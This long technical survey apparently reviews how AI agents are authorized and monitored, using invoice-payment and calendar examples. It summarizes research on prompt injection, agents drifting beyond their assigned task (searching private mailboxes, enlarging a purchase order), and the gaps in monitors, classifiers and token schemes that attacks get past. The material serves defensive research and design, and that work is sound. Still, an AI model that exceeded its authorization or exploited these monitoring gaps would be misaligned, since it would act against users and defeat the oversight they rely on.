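|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks total disclosure and refuses any excess | 0 of 60 |

The guard that tracked the total also blocked none of the 120 control runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Its success isn't surprising, since it enforced exactly the limit that defined a failure. The middle row is more informative because it shows that checking each action against the purpose made no measurable difference, as no single disclosure looked wrong. A second model, Gemma 4, never shared too much, with or without a guard.

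A final audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the calendar leak by changing the hidden reason while keeping the free slots the same. The model leaked nothing in 80 trials, so its true leak rate on these tasks is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. It also passed ten trials with an injected instruction to forward data and ten with a narrow limit on sharing.

An early analysis of the calendar trials reported a significant leak. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted a difference in wording as a leak. An auditor who compares runs can therefore also raise false alarms if *α* includes details that don't matter.

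### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about purpose and doesn't prove that intent can't be checked. Pandey and colleagues treat intent as a property of a single run, which a monitor can test by checking whether each action falls within the user's task. They assume that someone has already written a formal statement of the task. Such a statement might be fairly easy to write for "find a time for a team meeting", but it is harder for "pay Acme if the whole order has arrived".

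The bank could have told the two payment cases apart by obtaining the delivery record. In the calendar example, however, a monitor with every record from one run still couldn't establish a violation, because the rule compares runs.

A monitor that compares runs wouldn't solve the problem of intent either. It could confirm that the assistant's offers don't depend on private information even if the assistant is scheduling a meeting the user never wanted.

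### Drift through replanning

An agent can also leave the user's task behind by a series of reasonable steps. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant why Acme's March invoice is higher than February's. Nobody knows in advance what the assistant will need, so the grant lets it read invoices and contracts, email Acme and correct purchase orders. The run might go like this:

1. The assistant compares the invoices and finds a price increase.
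2. It reads the contract and finds that the increase exceeds an agreed cap.
3. It emails Acme to ask for a correction.
4. Acme offers to restore the old price if the company orders more.
5. The assistant changes the purchase order to accept.

The grant permits every call, and each step makes sense given what the assistant has just learned. But the manager asked only for an explanation, and the assistant has increased the order.

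*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in the agent's governing objective that no authenticated source has authorized. An agent that updates a security library while fixing a login bug has changed its plan but not its objective, whereas one that moves on to unrelated database queries has drifted. Under this definition, the assistant has clearly drifted by step 5. People could reasonably disagree about step 3, and a new instruction from the manager would make either step legitimate.

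Forbidding changes to the plan would prevent this but would make many agents useless. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that covers every possible change in advance has to permit so much that it no longer restricts the agent effectively. The alternative is to write a new policy whenever the plan changes, using what the agents have reported so far, but then a hostile report can influence the policy meant to limit its effects.

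In Kaer, their system for groups of agents, a failing agent can only give the planner a reason from a fixed list, so it can't pass on hidden instructions. The planner then repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations, and software checks that the new plan uses only capabilities the user has authorized. With two recent OpenAI models, Kaer blocked 92% and 88% of attacks on replanning, compared with 70% and 80% for the strongest earlier defense, ControlValve. But Mallick and colleagues don't try to stop an agent from misusing capabilities that its subtask includes. If the manager's policy allowed changes to purchase orders, a plan that accepted Acme's offer would pass the check.

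A changed plan may need new authority even if it still serves the original goal. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can process records for a report on its own computer or send them to an outside service. Either way it produces the report, but using the service discloses the records to another company. If the local software fails and the assistant switches to the service, its permission to read the records doesn't justify sending them there.

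### Drift without an attacker

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested how often agents go beyond their task when nobody is attacking them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record provided is enough to write it. An agent that goes beyond the task also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

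Researchers built 648 tasks, each with a proper way to finish and a tempting shortcut. The results of proper steps contain details that make an unauthorized next step seem natural, but no instructions to take it. Of the 13 models tested, those that completed the most tasks drifted into unauthorized steps in 43% to 61% of runs. This was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without drifting in 86% of the tasks analyzed.

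These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers designed every task to invite drift. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged that the proper route would work in only 70% of them. In these runs, agents tended to collect unnecessary data in the first half, and to expand the task or continue past its end in the second half. A grant that leaves out the manager's mailbox would stop the early drift. The later drift is harder to exclude, because whether an action counts as drift often depends on whether the agent should already have stopped.

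When a planner wrote out the steps for a separate executor, drift in Qwen3.6-35B fell from 61% to 8% of runs. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Cao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the apparent improvement to agents getting less done.

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) found that agents sometimes act on resources they have permission to access but were not assigned, and that restricting them to their assigned scope doesn't by itself prevent harm.

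Checking steps separately is a poor way to detect when an agent drifts from its authorized task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied runs in which agents drifted while using only ordinary system tools. It tested nine measures of individual steps with three models, and scored how well each separated drifting runs from normal ones, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best score was 73%. When a model instead judged the whole run by the agent's role, its goal and the evidence for its actions, the scores were 97% to 99%.

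Those whole-run scores were calculated after the runs had finished, when any damage would already have happened. He and colleagues also built a monitor that updates its judgment after each step. It worked well when a run departed from the task at a recognizable point, but less well when the agent kept doing plausible work after finishing or relied on weak evidence. In those cases, the monitor's success depended on whether the records showed that the task was complete. For the question about Acme's invoice, a record would have to show that the job ends with an explanation.

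## Tying grants to an approved task or plan

An assistant that a manager asks to explain Acme's price increase can enlarge the order instead, and still hold a valid token at every step. Each token lists permissions, but none records what the manager asked for. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, a 2026 post on Karl McGuinness's blog, describes this as a gap in OAuth, which governs credentials and delegation but not the lasting task they serve. Kasselman and colleagues deliberately left the same gap open in their advice on using OAuth for agents.

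*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes to fill this gap with a record called a Mission. A person approves a task once, and every token the agent gets for that task refers back to the record. The design is for jobs that involve several tokens or services. A ten-minute payment to Acme doesn't need it, because one short-lived token can cover the whole task. Suppose instead the manager asks the assistant to pay all of March's supplier invoices by Friday and email the receipts to the accountant.

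### From a description to an approved task

The assistant's program starts by sending the authorization server a structured description of the task, called a Mission Intent. This invented example leaves out access to the invoices themselves:

```json
{
  "goal": "Pay March's supplier invoices and email the receipts.",
  "resources": ["https://bank.example/mcp",
                "https://mail.example/mcp"],
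  "constraints": ["No payment above 1,200 euros."],
  "success_criteria": ["Every payment matches an invoice."],
  "expires_at": "2026-04-03T17:00:00Z",
  "controls": { "max_derivations": 50 }
}
```

The server treats all of this as an untrusted proposal. It works out which permissions the task needs and writes them as a list, the Authority Set, in the structured OAuth format from Lodderstedt and colleagues:

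```json
[
  { "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://bank.example/mcp",
    "actions": ["send_payment"],
    "constraints": {
      "max_amount": { "amount": "1200.00", "currency": "EUR" } } },
  { "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://mail.example/mcp",
    "actions": ["send_email"],
    "constraints": { "recipient_domain": "office.example" } }
]
```

These rules are coarser than Niyikiza's. The email rule permits any address at the office, not just the accountant's. None of the five standard constraints specifies a payee. A company can define its own constraint for this, but a bank that doesn't recognize it must refuse the payment. The 1,200-euro limit applies to each payment separately, and McGuinness leaves limits on total spending and the number of calls to an experimental companion document.

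The server can derive the permissions in two ways. The agent's program may list the exact permissions it requests in its description, and the server then narrows them according to company policy. The same description and policy version must always produce the same list, so that an auditor can repeat the step. Or the server can generate the list from the wording of the goal, perhaps with a language model. This carries all the risks of turning a request into a grant, and nobody can reliably reproduce the result. McGuinness prefers the first method when several companies' software has to work together.

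Next, the server asks the manager for approval. It must show the derived permissions, with the goal and expiry time as context. A screen that shows only "Pay March's supplier invoices" doesn't comply, because the manager couldn't see which permissions the server had derived from those words. The server must also keep the list of permissions visually separate from text the agent supplied. Otherwise, a cleverly written goal could look like one of the permissions.

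The success criteria could still mislead the manager, because "Every payment matches an invoice" looks like a rule, but the server must not use it to grant or restrict anything. McGuinness recommends that servers make clear which of the limits shown on the screen they enforce.

### What the two hashes cover

Once the manager agrees, the server computes two hashes. In simplified form:

```
intent_hash    = SHA-256("mission-intent", server, description)
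authority_hash = SHA-256("mission-authority-set", server, permissions)
```

It first puts the data in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of named fields don't affect the result. The label at the front prevents anyone from passing off one kind of hash as the other. The server's address prevents anyone from presenting an object approved on one server as approved on another.

McGuinness uses two hashes because the bank enforces permissions and may never see the task description, while an auditor may want to check the description. Each Mission also has its own random identifier, because two tasks can have identical permissions. If the manager approves the same permissions for April's invoices, the second `authority_hash` will match the first.

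By default, tokens include the `authority_hash` but not the `intent_hash`, which stays in the authorization server's record. If someone with control of that server rewrote the goal and recalculated the hash, the tokens already issued would not reveal the change. An auditor would need an independent copy of the original hash to detect it.

Neither hash records what appeared on the manager's screen. A faulty approval page could hide the payment permission while the server correctly hashed the full list. A companion document adds a hash of the information the server meant to display, but McGuinness acknowledges that this doesn't capture the pixels on the screen either.

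### Tokens that stop when the task does

The assistant can now request access tokens, which last five minutes in McGuinness's examples. Each contains some or all of the approved permissions, plus a reference to the Mission:

```json
"mission": {
  "id": "msn_8RfX...",
  "issuer": "https://login.office.example",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3Kv..."
}
```

The bank can check the token's signature and permissions without contacting the authorization server. It usually can't recompute the hash, because its token lists only the bank permissions while the hash also covers email. It can still log the reference, so an auditor can connect the payment to emails sent for the same task.

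A bank that supports only traditional OAuth scopes won't enforce the 1,200-euro limit, so the company would have to route payments through another service that does.

Before issuing or refreshing any token, the authorization server checks that the Mission is still active. Suppose the manager cancels the Mission at 10:00. The assistant can't get any more tokens, but a five-minute token issued at 9:58 will work until 10:03. The bank can prevent this by checking the token with the authorization server on every request, which the design permits but doesn't require. Cancelling the Mission doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through.

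The `max_derivations` setting limits how many times the server issues tokens, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on token uses. The assistant could make many payments with each token, so a limit of 50 could allow hundreds of payments.

### Why the plan grants nothing

The assistant also makes a plan, such as paying Acme first and having a helper send the receipts. McGuinness treats the plan as the agent's own strategy and says it "grants nothing". The assistant can therefore pay Borealis first or try another way of matching invoices without asking anyone.

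Keeping permissions separate from the plan also limits what an attacker gains by changing the plan. If hidden text causes the assistant to add "download the customer list", the server still won't issue a token for the customer database. If the plan determined permissions, anyone who could influence the plan could expand them.

Dividing work among helpers doesn't create new authority. A helper can use a permission only if the manager's approved list marks it as delegable, and no permission is delegable by default. The authorization server issues the helper's token and ties it to the helper's own key. Getting a token from the server is slower than narrowing a grant offline, but it lets the server refuse to issue one once the manager has cancelled the job.

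If Borealis's invoice is for 1,450 euros, the server must refuse to raise the limit, even when the larger payment clearly serves the goal. The manager has to approve a new Mission. A new service, an extra action or a later deadline also needs new approval. Without this rule, the hash would refer to the permissions the manager approved while the agent used broader ones.

Asking for broader limits later means another interruption, so the agent's developer has a reason to ask for generous limits at the start. For open-ended jobs, McGuinness recommends rules that can cover items not listed in advance. For example, a permission could cover any invoice issued in March. This lets the agent handle an invoice from an unexpected supplier, but it also lets a hijacked agent handle a fraudulent invoice dated that month.

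McGuinness's design checks that a token stays within the approved permissions. It explicitly excludes checking whether an action serves the task's purpose, and leaves the evaluation of each action to a separate layer. McGuinness warns that, within those permissions, an active Mission "can become ambient authority for individual consequential actions". For example, the assistant could pay the same March invoice twice, and both payments would refer to the correct task.

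### AAuth and a task in ordinary language

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) relies on someone to interpret the task. Hardt also edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, but AAuth is a separate protocol. Missions are optional in AAuth. In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness withdrew an earlier objection that AAuth had no clear place for durable authority over a task.

An earlier draft, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), traces the idea to a military doctrine in which commanders set an objective and constraints and let their units decide how to proceed. In AAuth, the agent describes the job in ordinary text and sends it to a person server, a service that represents the user. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two adults, with a budget of around $5,000 and an instruction to propose an itinerary before booking. The user can question the agent and change the text before approving it.

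The person server hashes the approved mission, including the description and the time of approval. When an agent requests a token under a mission, the token includes this hash. Hardt uses a hash because the server could later attach different text to an ordinary identifier. AAuth's tokens are therefore tied to the wording of the task, unlike McGuinness's default tokens.

The mission may list approved tools and services, but neither list is a hard limit. Agents often run tools on their own machines, where no other party in the protocol can see them, so the use of an unlisted tool can be detected only afterward, and only if it appears in the log. An agent may also request access to unlisted services. The person server decides whether to grant it based on the mission, the agent's stated justification and earlier requests.

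Hardt argues that fixed rules can't settle every such question. A policy program can check whether an agent has permission to read a database, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Hardt also doubts that many independent services will ever agree on a common vocabulary for purposes. The decision may therefore fall to the user, a set of rules or another AI agent.

If the planned hotel is full, the agent records an update and may propose a similar hotel nearby. The person server can accept this itself or ask the user. The original mission and its hash stay the same, and existing tokens remain valid. An auditor must read the accepted updates too, because the hash in the tokens identifies only what the user approved at the start.

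For Borealis's larger invoice, AAuth could be much more convenient than McGuinness's design, because the assistant could explain the higher amount and the person server could allow the payment without disturbing the manager. But the assistant writes that explanation, so any hidden instructions in the invoice may influence what the person server receives.

The person server also evaluates requests for tokens, not every call the agent makes with them. In two of AAuth's five access modes, it is not involved in authorizing access to the service. It can log other actions only if the agent reports them, and a hijacked agent could leave some out.

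### Agentic JWT and fixed workflows

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposed a token that identifies an agent by its configuration and can also tie each action to a workflow step. A later Internet-Draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), explains how this works.

An administrator registers each agent with a checksum, a SHA-256 hash of its system prompt, tools and model settings. When the agent needs a token, a library in its program computes the checksum again. The authorization server refuses the request if the two values differ. This can detect a changed system prompt or an added tool.

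An agent hijacked by a malicious invoice keeps the same checksum, because the invoice isn't part of the configuration. But even a harmless correction to the system prompt changes the checksum, so someone has to register the agent again.

Workflow checks are optional. In Goswami's example, an agent that repairs security flaws in software must analyze the project and write a repair plan before it can get a token to apply the patch. If a step needs human approval, the server also checks that the most recent approval step is complete. These checks can enforce an order of steps, which separate lists of permitted tools would not.

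But the server gets the list of completed steps from the agent's own software, so the list is only as reliable as that software. An attacker who controlled the software, and not just the model inside it, could report an approval that never happened or send the registered checksum instead of computing a new one. A safer design would have the approval service send its decision directly to the authorization server.

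An agent can also follow the steps in the right order and still do the wrong thing within a step. In Goswami's example, the patching agent receives the scope `repo:write`, which doesn't specify what the agent may change. A workflow could require approval before every payment and still let the assistant pay the wrong supplier afterwards.

### Reasons recorded before an action

Another approach is to make the agent give a reason before it acts. AAuth records the reasons agents give when requesting tokens. If the assistant writes "Borealis's invoice is due today", the manager can later check this against the invoice. Recording the reason in advance also prevents the assistant from inventing a better one once the outcome is known.

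A timestamp and signature can prove when the program submitted an explanation but not that the explanation is true, as with the declared purpose in *AGENTCAP*. McGuinness treats checking whether an agent's declared reasoning fits its task as a separate problem, outside both the Mission and the layer that checks individual actions.

The Intent Chain, a draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026, records what passes between agents. Each agent signs a hash of its input and a hash of its output. If one agent sends a harmful instruction to another, the sender's operator can't later claim that a filter added the instruction on the way. The signatures help establish which agent introduced a mistake, but they don't show that an output was a sensible response to the input.

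The designs commit to quite different things:

| Design | What the record fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-Bound Authorization | the task description and permissions | whether a permitted action serves the task |
| AAuth mission | the original task description | how the person server interprets it |
| Agentic JWT with a workflow | the agent's configuration and the order of steps | whether the agent does each step properly |
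| Recorded justification | what the agent said beforehand | whether it is true |
| Intent Chain | each agent's input and output | whether one follows from the other |

### Payment mandates

Payments are the most concrete case because buyers, merchants and banks already agree on what a price, a currency and a payee are. Suppose the office manager wants ten desk lamps. The Agent Payments Protocol, as Google first published it in September 2025, handles the purchase differently depending on whether the manager is there to approve it:

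| | Manager present | Manager absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager signs | a Cart Mandate for ten named lamps at 380 euros in total | an Intent Mandate describing the lamps, with conditions for the purchase |
| When | after the assistant has found them | before the assistant starts shopping |
| What the assistant chooses | which lamps to propose | which lamps to buy |

When the manager is present, the merchant signs the cart first, committing itself to the items and price. The manager then reviews the cart and signs it too. The assistant can't substitute another lamp without invalidating the signatures. The payment network and the bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

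When the manager is absent, nobody knows at the time of signing what the final cart will contain. The manager might ask for lamps that are "bright enough for reading", from either of two shops, by the end of the week. Software can check the shop and date precisely, but it can't use the signature to check whether the lamps are bright enough. The signed description may still help settle a later dispute.

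Mastercard's Verifiable Intent makes a similar distinction. If the buyer confirms the final purchase, the buyer's signature covers its exact details. If the agent will buy alone, the buyer signs a set of limits and authorizes the agent's key. The agent later signs the purchase it has chosen, and a verifier can check that it falls within those limits.

As a compromise, a shop could hold the lamps until the manager returns to approve the cart. This works for an ordinary delivery but not for concert tickets that sell out in a minute. Buyers can approve fewer of the exact details when they need the agent to act sooner.

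### Binding to steps or to goals

The same trade-off affects longer jobs. Suppose the company registers a workflow for the March invoices: read the invoice, match it to an order, get approval, pay the full amount and send the receipt. On Wednesday, Borealis sends a credit note for damaged goods. The assistant should subtract the credit from the payment, but the workflow has no such step.

The company can either stop the assistant until someone updates the workflow or add steps in advance for credit notes, partial deliveries, disputed charges and anything else that might happen. The second option leads to the overly broad policies that Mallick and colleagues warn about.

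A goal such as "pay what we owe for March" covers the credit note without having to be changed. It might also cover an invoice that arrives late, or a discount for paying April's bill early, so someone has to decide what the manager meant. The manager can answer reliably but may not be available. A model is always quick to answer, but it may misunderstand the request or believe a dishonest explanation. Writing exact rules for these cases brings back the problem with the workflow.

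McGuinness avoids the choice by fixing permissions instead. The assistant can apply the credit note, because a smaller payment is still below the limit, but it can also ignore the note and pay the full amount. The plan can change freely because this layer doesn't check whether the new plan is good.

A company could use different kinds of binding for different parts of a task. It could fix the order of the few steps where order matters, such as approval before payment, and let the assistant decide how to match the invoices. The manager could then approve the exact amount and payee for each payment. This would reduce the judgment required at the most expensive step, but the manager would have to give approval several times before Friday.

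Hashing a goal such as "Pay March's supplier invoices" lets a manager and an auditor confirm that they are reading the same text, because changing even one letter produces a different hash. But the hash stays the same if the agent pays the wrong invoice, so hashing doesn't resolve the dilemma. Someone still has to read the goal and look at the payment to decide whether the payment follows from it.

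### Where the standards stood in late 2026

None of these proposals for agent tasks had become an IETF standard by late 2026. The latest published versions were all individual drafts:

| Proposal | Version | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic JWT | 01, June 2026 | 29 December 2026 |
| Mission-Bound Authorization | 00, 6 July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| AAuth | 11, 25 September 2026 | 29 March 2027 |

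McGuinness's draft and Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) both have "Web Authorization Protocol", the OAuth working group's formal name, at the top of the first page. Authors can put a group's name there before the group has adopted their work, so the heading doesn't show adoption. When the OAuth group adopts a draft, the file name normally begins with `draft-ietf-oauth`, and none of these drafts has a file name that does.

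The group was working on parts that such systems could use. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* includes a May 2026 draft on identity assertions, which McGuinness co-wrote. The draft helps an application use a person's login with one organization to get access at another. The group also had a draft on transaction tokens, which carry information about a request between services. McGuinness leaves a standard way of including a Mission in those tokens to future work.

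The individual proposals treat OAuth differently. McGuinness adds a new object to it, while Goswami adds a new way to request tokens and discloses a related US patent application. Kumar uses existing OAuth mechanisms where possible and defines no new token fields or endpoints. Hardt argues that OAuth's assumptions don't suit agents, partly because a client's identity at one authorization server has no meaning at another.

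McGuinness's proposal also includes companion drafts on widening a task, evidence of consent, status, cancellation notices, spending limits and use across organizations. The main document's optional rules for helpers depend on another individual draft, so the main document can't become a standard before that draft does.

Even with a finished standard, different servers could translate "pay March's supplier invoices" into different permissions. McGuinness leaves that translation to each organization's policy and mentions a shared list of task types and matching permissions only as possible future work.

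## Checking each action against the request

A record of the task the manager approved is only useful if something compares each payment with it. When the agent makes a call, software can trace where the call's values came from, compare the call with limits declared for the task, have a model judge it, or ask the manager to confirm it. The forged Acme invoice is a hard test for all four checks because it contains no hidden instructions, only a criminal's account number in place of Acme's.

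### Where a value came from

A grant that names Acme's account blocks payments to anyone else. But an issuer who doesn't know the payee in advance might permit payment to any account. The enforcement point can then refuse a payment if the account number appears only in content an outsider could have written. The system in *AGENTCAP* (November 2026) combines this check with several others.

Whenever the agent proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it. The token has 13 fields:

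| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the token | token identifier, reference to an audit record |
| Tie it to one user of the token | agent, session |
| State what it permits | action, resource, declared intent |
| Limit its use | time of issue, expiry, number of calls |
| Record the conditions | trust score at issue, prerequisites, forbidden combinations |

None of these fields holds the payee or the amount. The engine checks the arguments before it issues the token. The gateway later verifies the token, but compares only the action and resource with the call. The design therefore relies on trusted software between the two to pass on the same arguments that the engine checked.

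The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold, which it tests in this order:

1. The agent is not in isolation after earlier refusals.
2. The tool appears in the policy's catalog.
3. Each protected argument has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough for this tool.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, in the same session, for every prerequisite tool.
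7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

In the sample banking policy, an agent can send money only if it has a trust score of at least 0.8 and a token for checking the balance. The payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The policy protects the choice of recipient but not the amount, so hidden text could still increase the amount sent to the right person.

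One refusal cuts the agent's trust score from 0.8 to 0.56. Each normal call then closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal calls to meet the trust requirement and pay anyone again.

For the source check, the policy's author labels the user's instruction and certain application data as trusted, and free text from tools as untrusted. The software records which values each source contained. Suppose a hidden instruction in a transaction record leads the agent to try to pay a stranger. The declared purpose is acceptable, but the stranger's account appears only in the record, so the engine refuses the payment. If the account had also appeared in the user's instruction, the engine would allow the payment.

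The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, and on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks that try to steal data or cause direct harm:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with the system | User's task completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
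| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

In tests without attacks, agents using the system completed 2 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks than agents without it. Some attacks still worked against GPT-4o because they only needed the agent to write a misleading reply, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labeled.

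These results are good, but the conditions were favorable because the researchers knew the benchmark's tasks when they wrote the policies. This also makes the comparison with *Progent* uneven, since Progent had to generate its policies as it ran. Progent stopped about as many attacks but completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9%. The researchers ran each test once, and no attacker adapted to the defense.

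### How much the source check contributes

The main tests in *AGENTCAP* compare the whole system against no defense, so they don't show how much the source check contributed. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this check in a monitor called PACT, which gives each argument a role. A web page may supply the body of an email, which is only content, but not the recipient, which determines where the email goes.

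In a controlled test with perfect source labels, PACT blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task. Without its record of where values came from in earlier steps, it blocked only 80% of attacks, because a hostile value could lose its label by passing through another tool. With that record but without the roles, it still blocked every attack but allowed only 40% of legitimate tasks. On 20 real MCP tools, however, PACT's automatic labeling identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time.

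Even perfect labels can't catch a wrong value from a trusted source. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, and a source check accepts it because the directory is trustworthy. In 50 tests of this kind, a source check alone allowed every wrong call. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with a record of what the user asked for, and it blocked all 50.

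Of the 200 attacks in the main set, 50.5% succeeded against the source check alone and 12.0% against IntentFlow. All the attacks that got past IntentFlow changed free text, such as an email's subject line. Most of the improvement came from comparing values with the request and from separate rules for database queries. Tracing sources accounted for at most 16 of the 176 attacks that IntentFlow blocked. But Ameur and colleagues gave the system a perfect record of what each user wanted. A system that had to infer this would make mistakes, and tracing sources would probably matter more.

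### Tracking data through a fixed program

The best-known earlier design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. For the Acme invoice, the program might be:

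```
invoice = read_file("/invoices/acme-2026-03.pdf")
bill    = extract(invoice, ["account", "amount"])
receipt = send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
send_email("accountant@office.example", receipt)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. A hidden line in the invoice can't add a step that forwards the finance mailbox, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the invoice. The line can still change the account number that `extract` returns. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and passes the labels to anything computed from that value. Just before the payment, a policy can block it if the account number came from the invoice.

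Later work has extended CaMeL in three directions. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. One of their rules, in slightly simplified form, is:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_untrusted ∨ amount_untrusted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The program above breaks this rule, so the checker would report the offending path, and the privileged model could write a new program that looks up Acme's account in the supplier records. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

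Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, an orchestrator summarizes the result, and a third agent sends the message. CaMeL protects each agent individually, but the orchestrator pastes the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treats the whole instruction as its user's own words. A hidden line from the database then makes that agent email the applicants' data to an outsider.

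Their solution is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a test with several models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

PACT is designed mainly to allow legitimate tasks that CaMeL blocks. With the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, both systems blocked every attack. Agents using those models completed 29% to 31% of ordinary tasks under CaMeL, 38% to 46% under PACT, and 46% to 60% without a defense.

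All these designs restrict which values a call can contain, and CaMeL also restricts which calls an agent can make. None of them shows why the agent made a permitted call, so they wouldn't stop the assistant from paying Acme before the whole order had arrived.

### Limits declared for the task

A system can also compare each call with a description of the task that someone wrote before the agent started. In *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), this description is called the session intent, and the agent can't change it. It contains the task's objective in words, patterns for the resources the agent may use, the kinds of action the agent may take, and the resources it must never touch. It can also specify which resources each kind of action may affect.

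The paper proves that such a description can only restrict an agent. Let *R* and *A* be the resources and kinds of action that the agent's existing authority permits, and *R′* and *A′* those that the description permits. The software accepts a description only if *R′* ⊆ *R* and *A′* ⊆ *A*. Any call the description permits uses a resource in *R′* and an action in *A′*, so the existing authority already permitted both. A careless description can leave the agent with too much authority, but it can't give the agent a tool or file it didn't already have.

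This proof doesn't cover one exception. *Bounded Agents* also forbids certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and sending a message outside the company. If the description explicitly permits both actions, the system lifts the ban on combining them. A broad description can therefore remove a protection without adding any new action.

To test the system, the researcher simulated a completely hijacked model by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The session intent reduced the success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that altered something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment, the rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across all types of attack, 18 of 609 still succeeded, 14 of which used the same kind of action as the user's task. For example, a task that required writing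 to the calendar also let the attacker create an event.

The check is weak because it matches strings and categories without interpreting their meaning. A pattern such as `/invoices/*` accepts any file in the folder, including a forged one, and "make a payment" covers a payment to a criminal as well as one to Acme. Even if the objective says "pay Acme", the patterns don't interpret it, and the system deliberately leaves the details of individual arguments to other software. The system also lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright.

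### Auto mode in Claude Code

A model can interpret a request like "pay Acme", which a string pattern can't. A model that judges each call also has the actual arguments, which a model writing a grant in advance doesn't. The most widely used example is probably auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval.

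The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain hidden instructions. But if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

In the original tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the branch's history.

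Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests. After the safety company Apollo Research found successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with no safeguards, so that test is mainly evidence that the models themselves are hard to hijack.

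Auto mode depends on correctly identifying the user's words. When an orchestrator delegates a task to a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the task. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call testers presented when they had put an instruction to make that call in the user's input. Allowing such calls is often correct, since users may ask for unusual things, but it offers little protection to a user who pastes in hostile text.

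### A planner without tools

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) removes all of the planning model's access to tools. For each step, the planner writes a short contract that names the objects to be changed and quotes the user's words as justification. Code checks that the user wrote those words. A smaller model then reads the contract and the user's messages and writes the tool call, leaving out anything the user didn't request. The researchers assume this model will try to follow the user, but not that it will always be right. It never receives the tool's output, which goes only to the planner.

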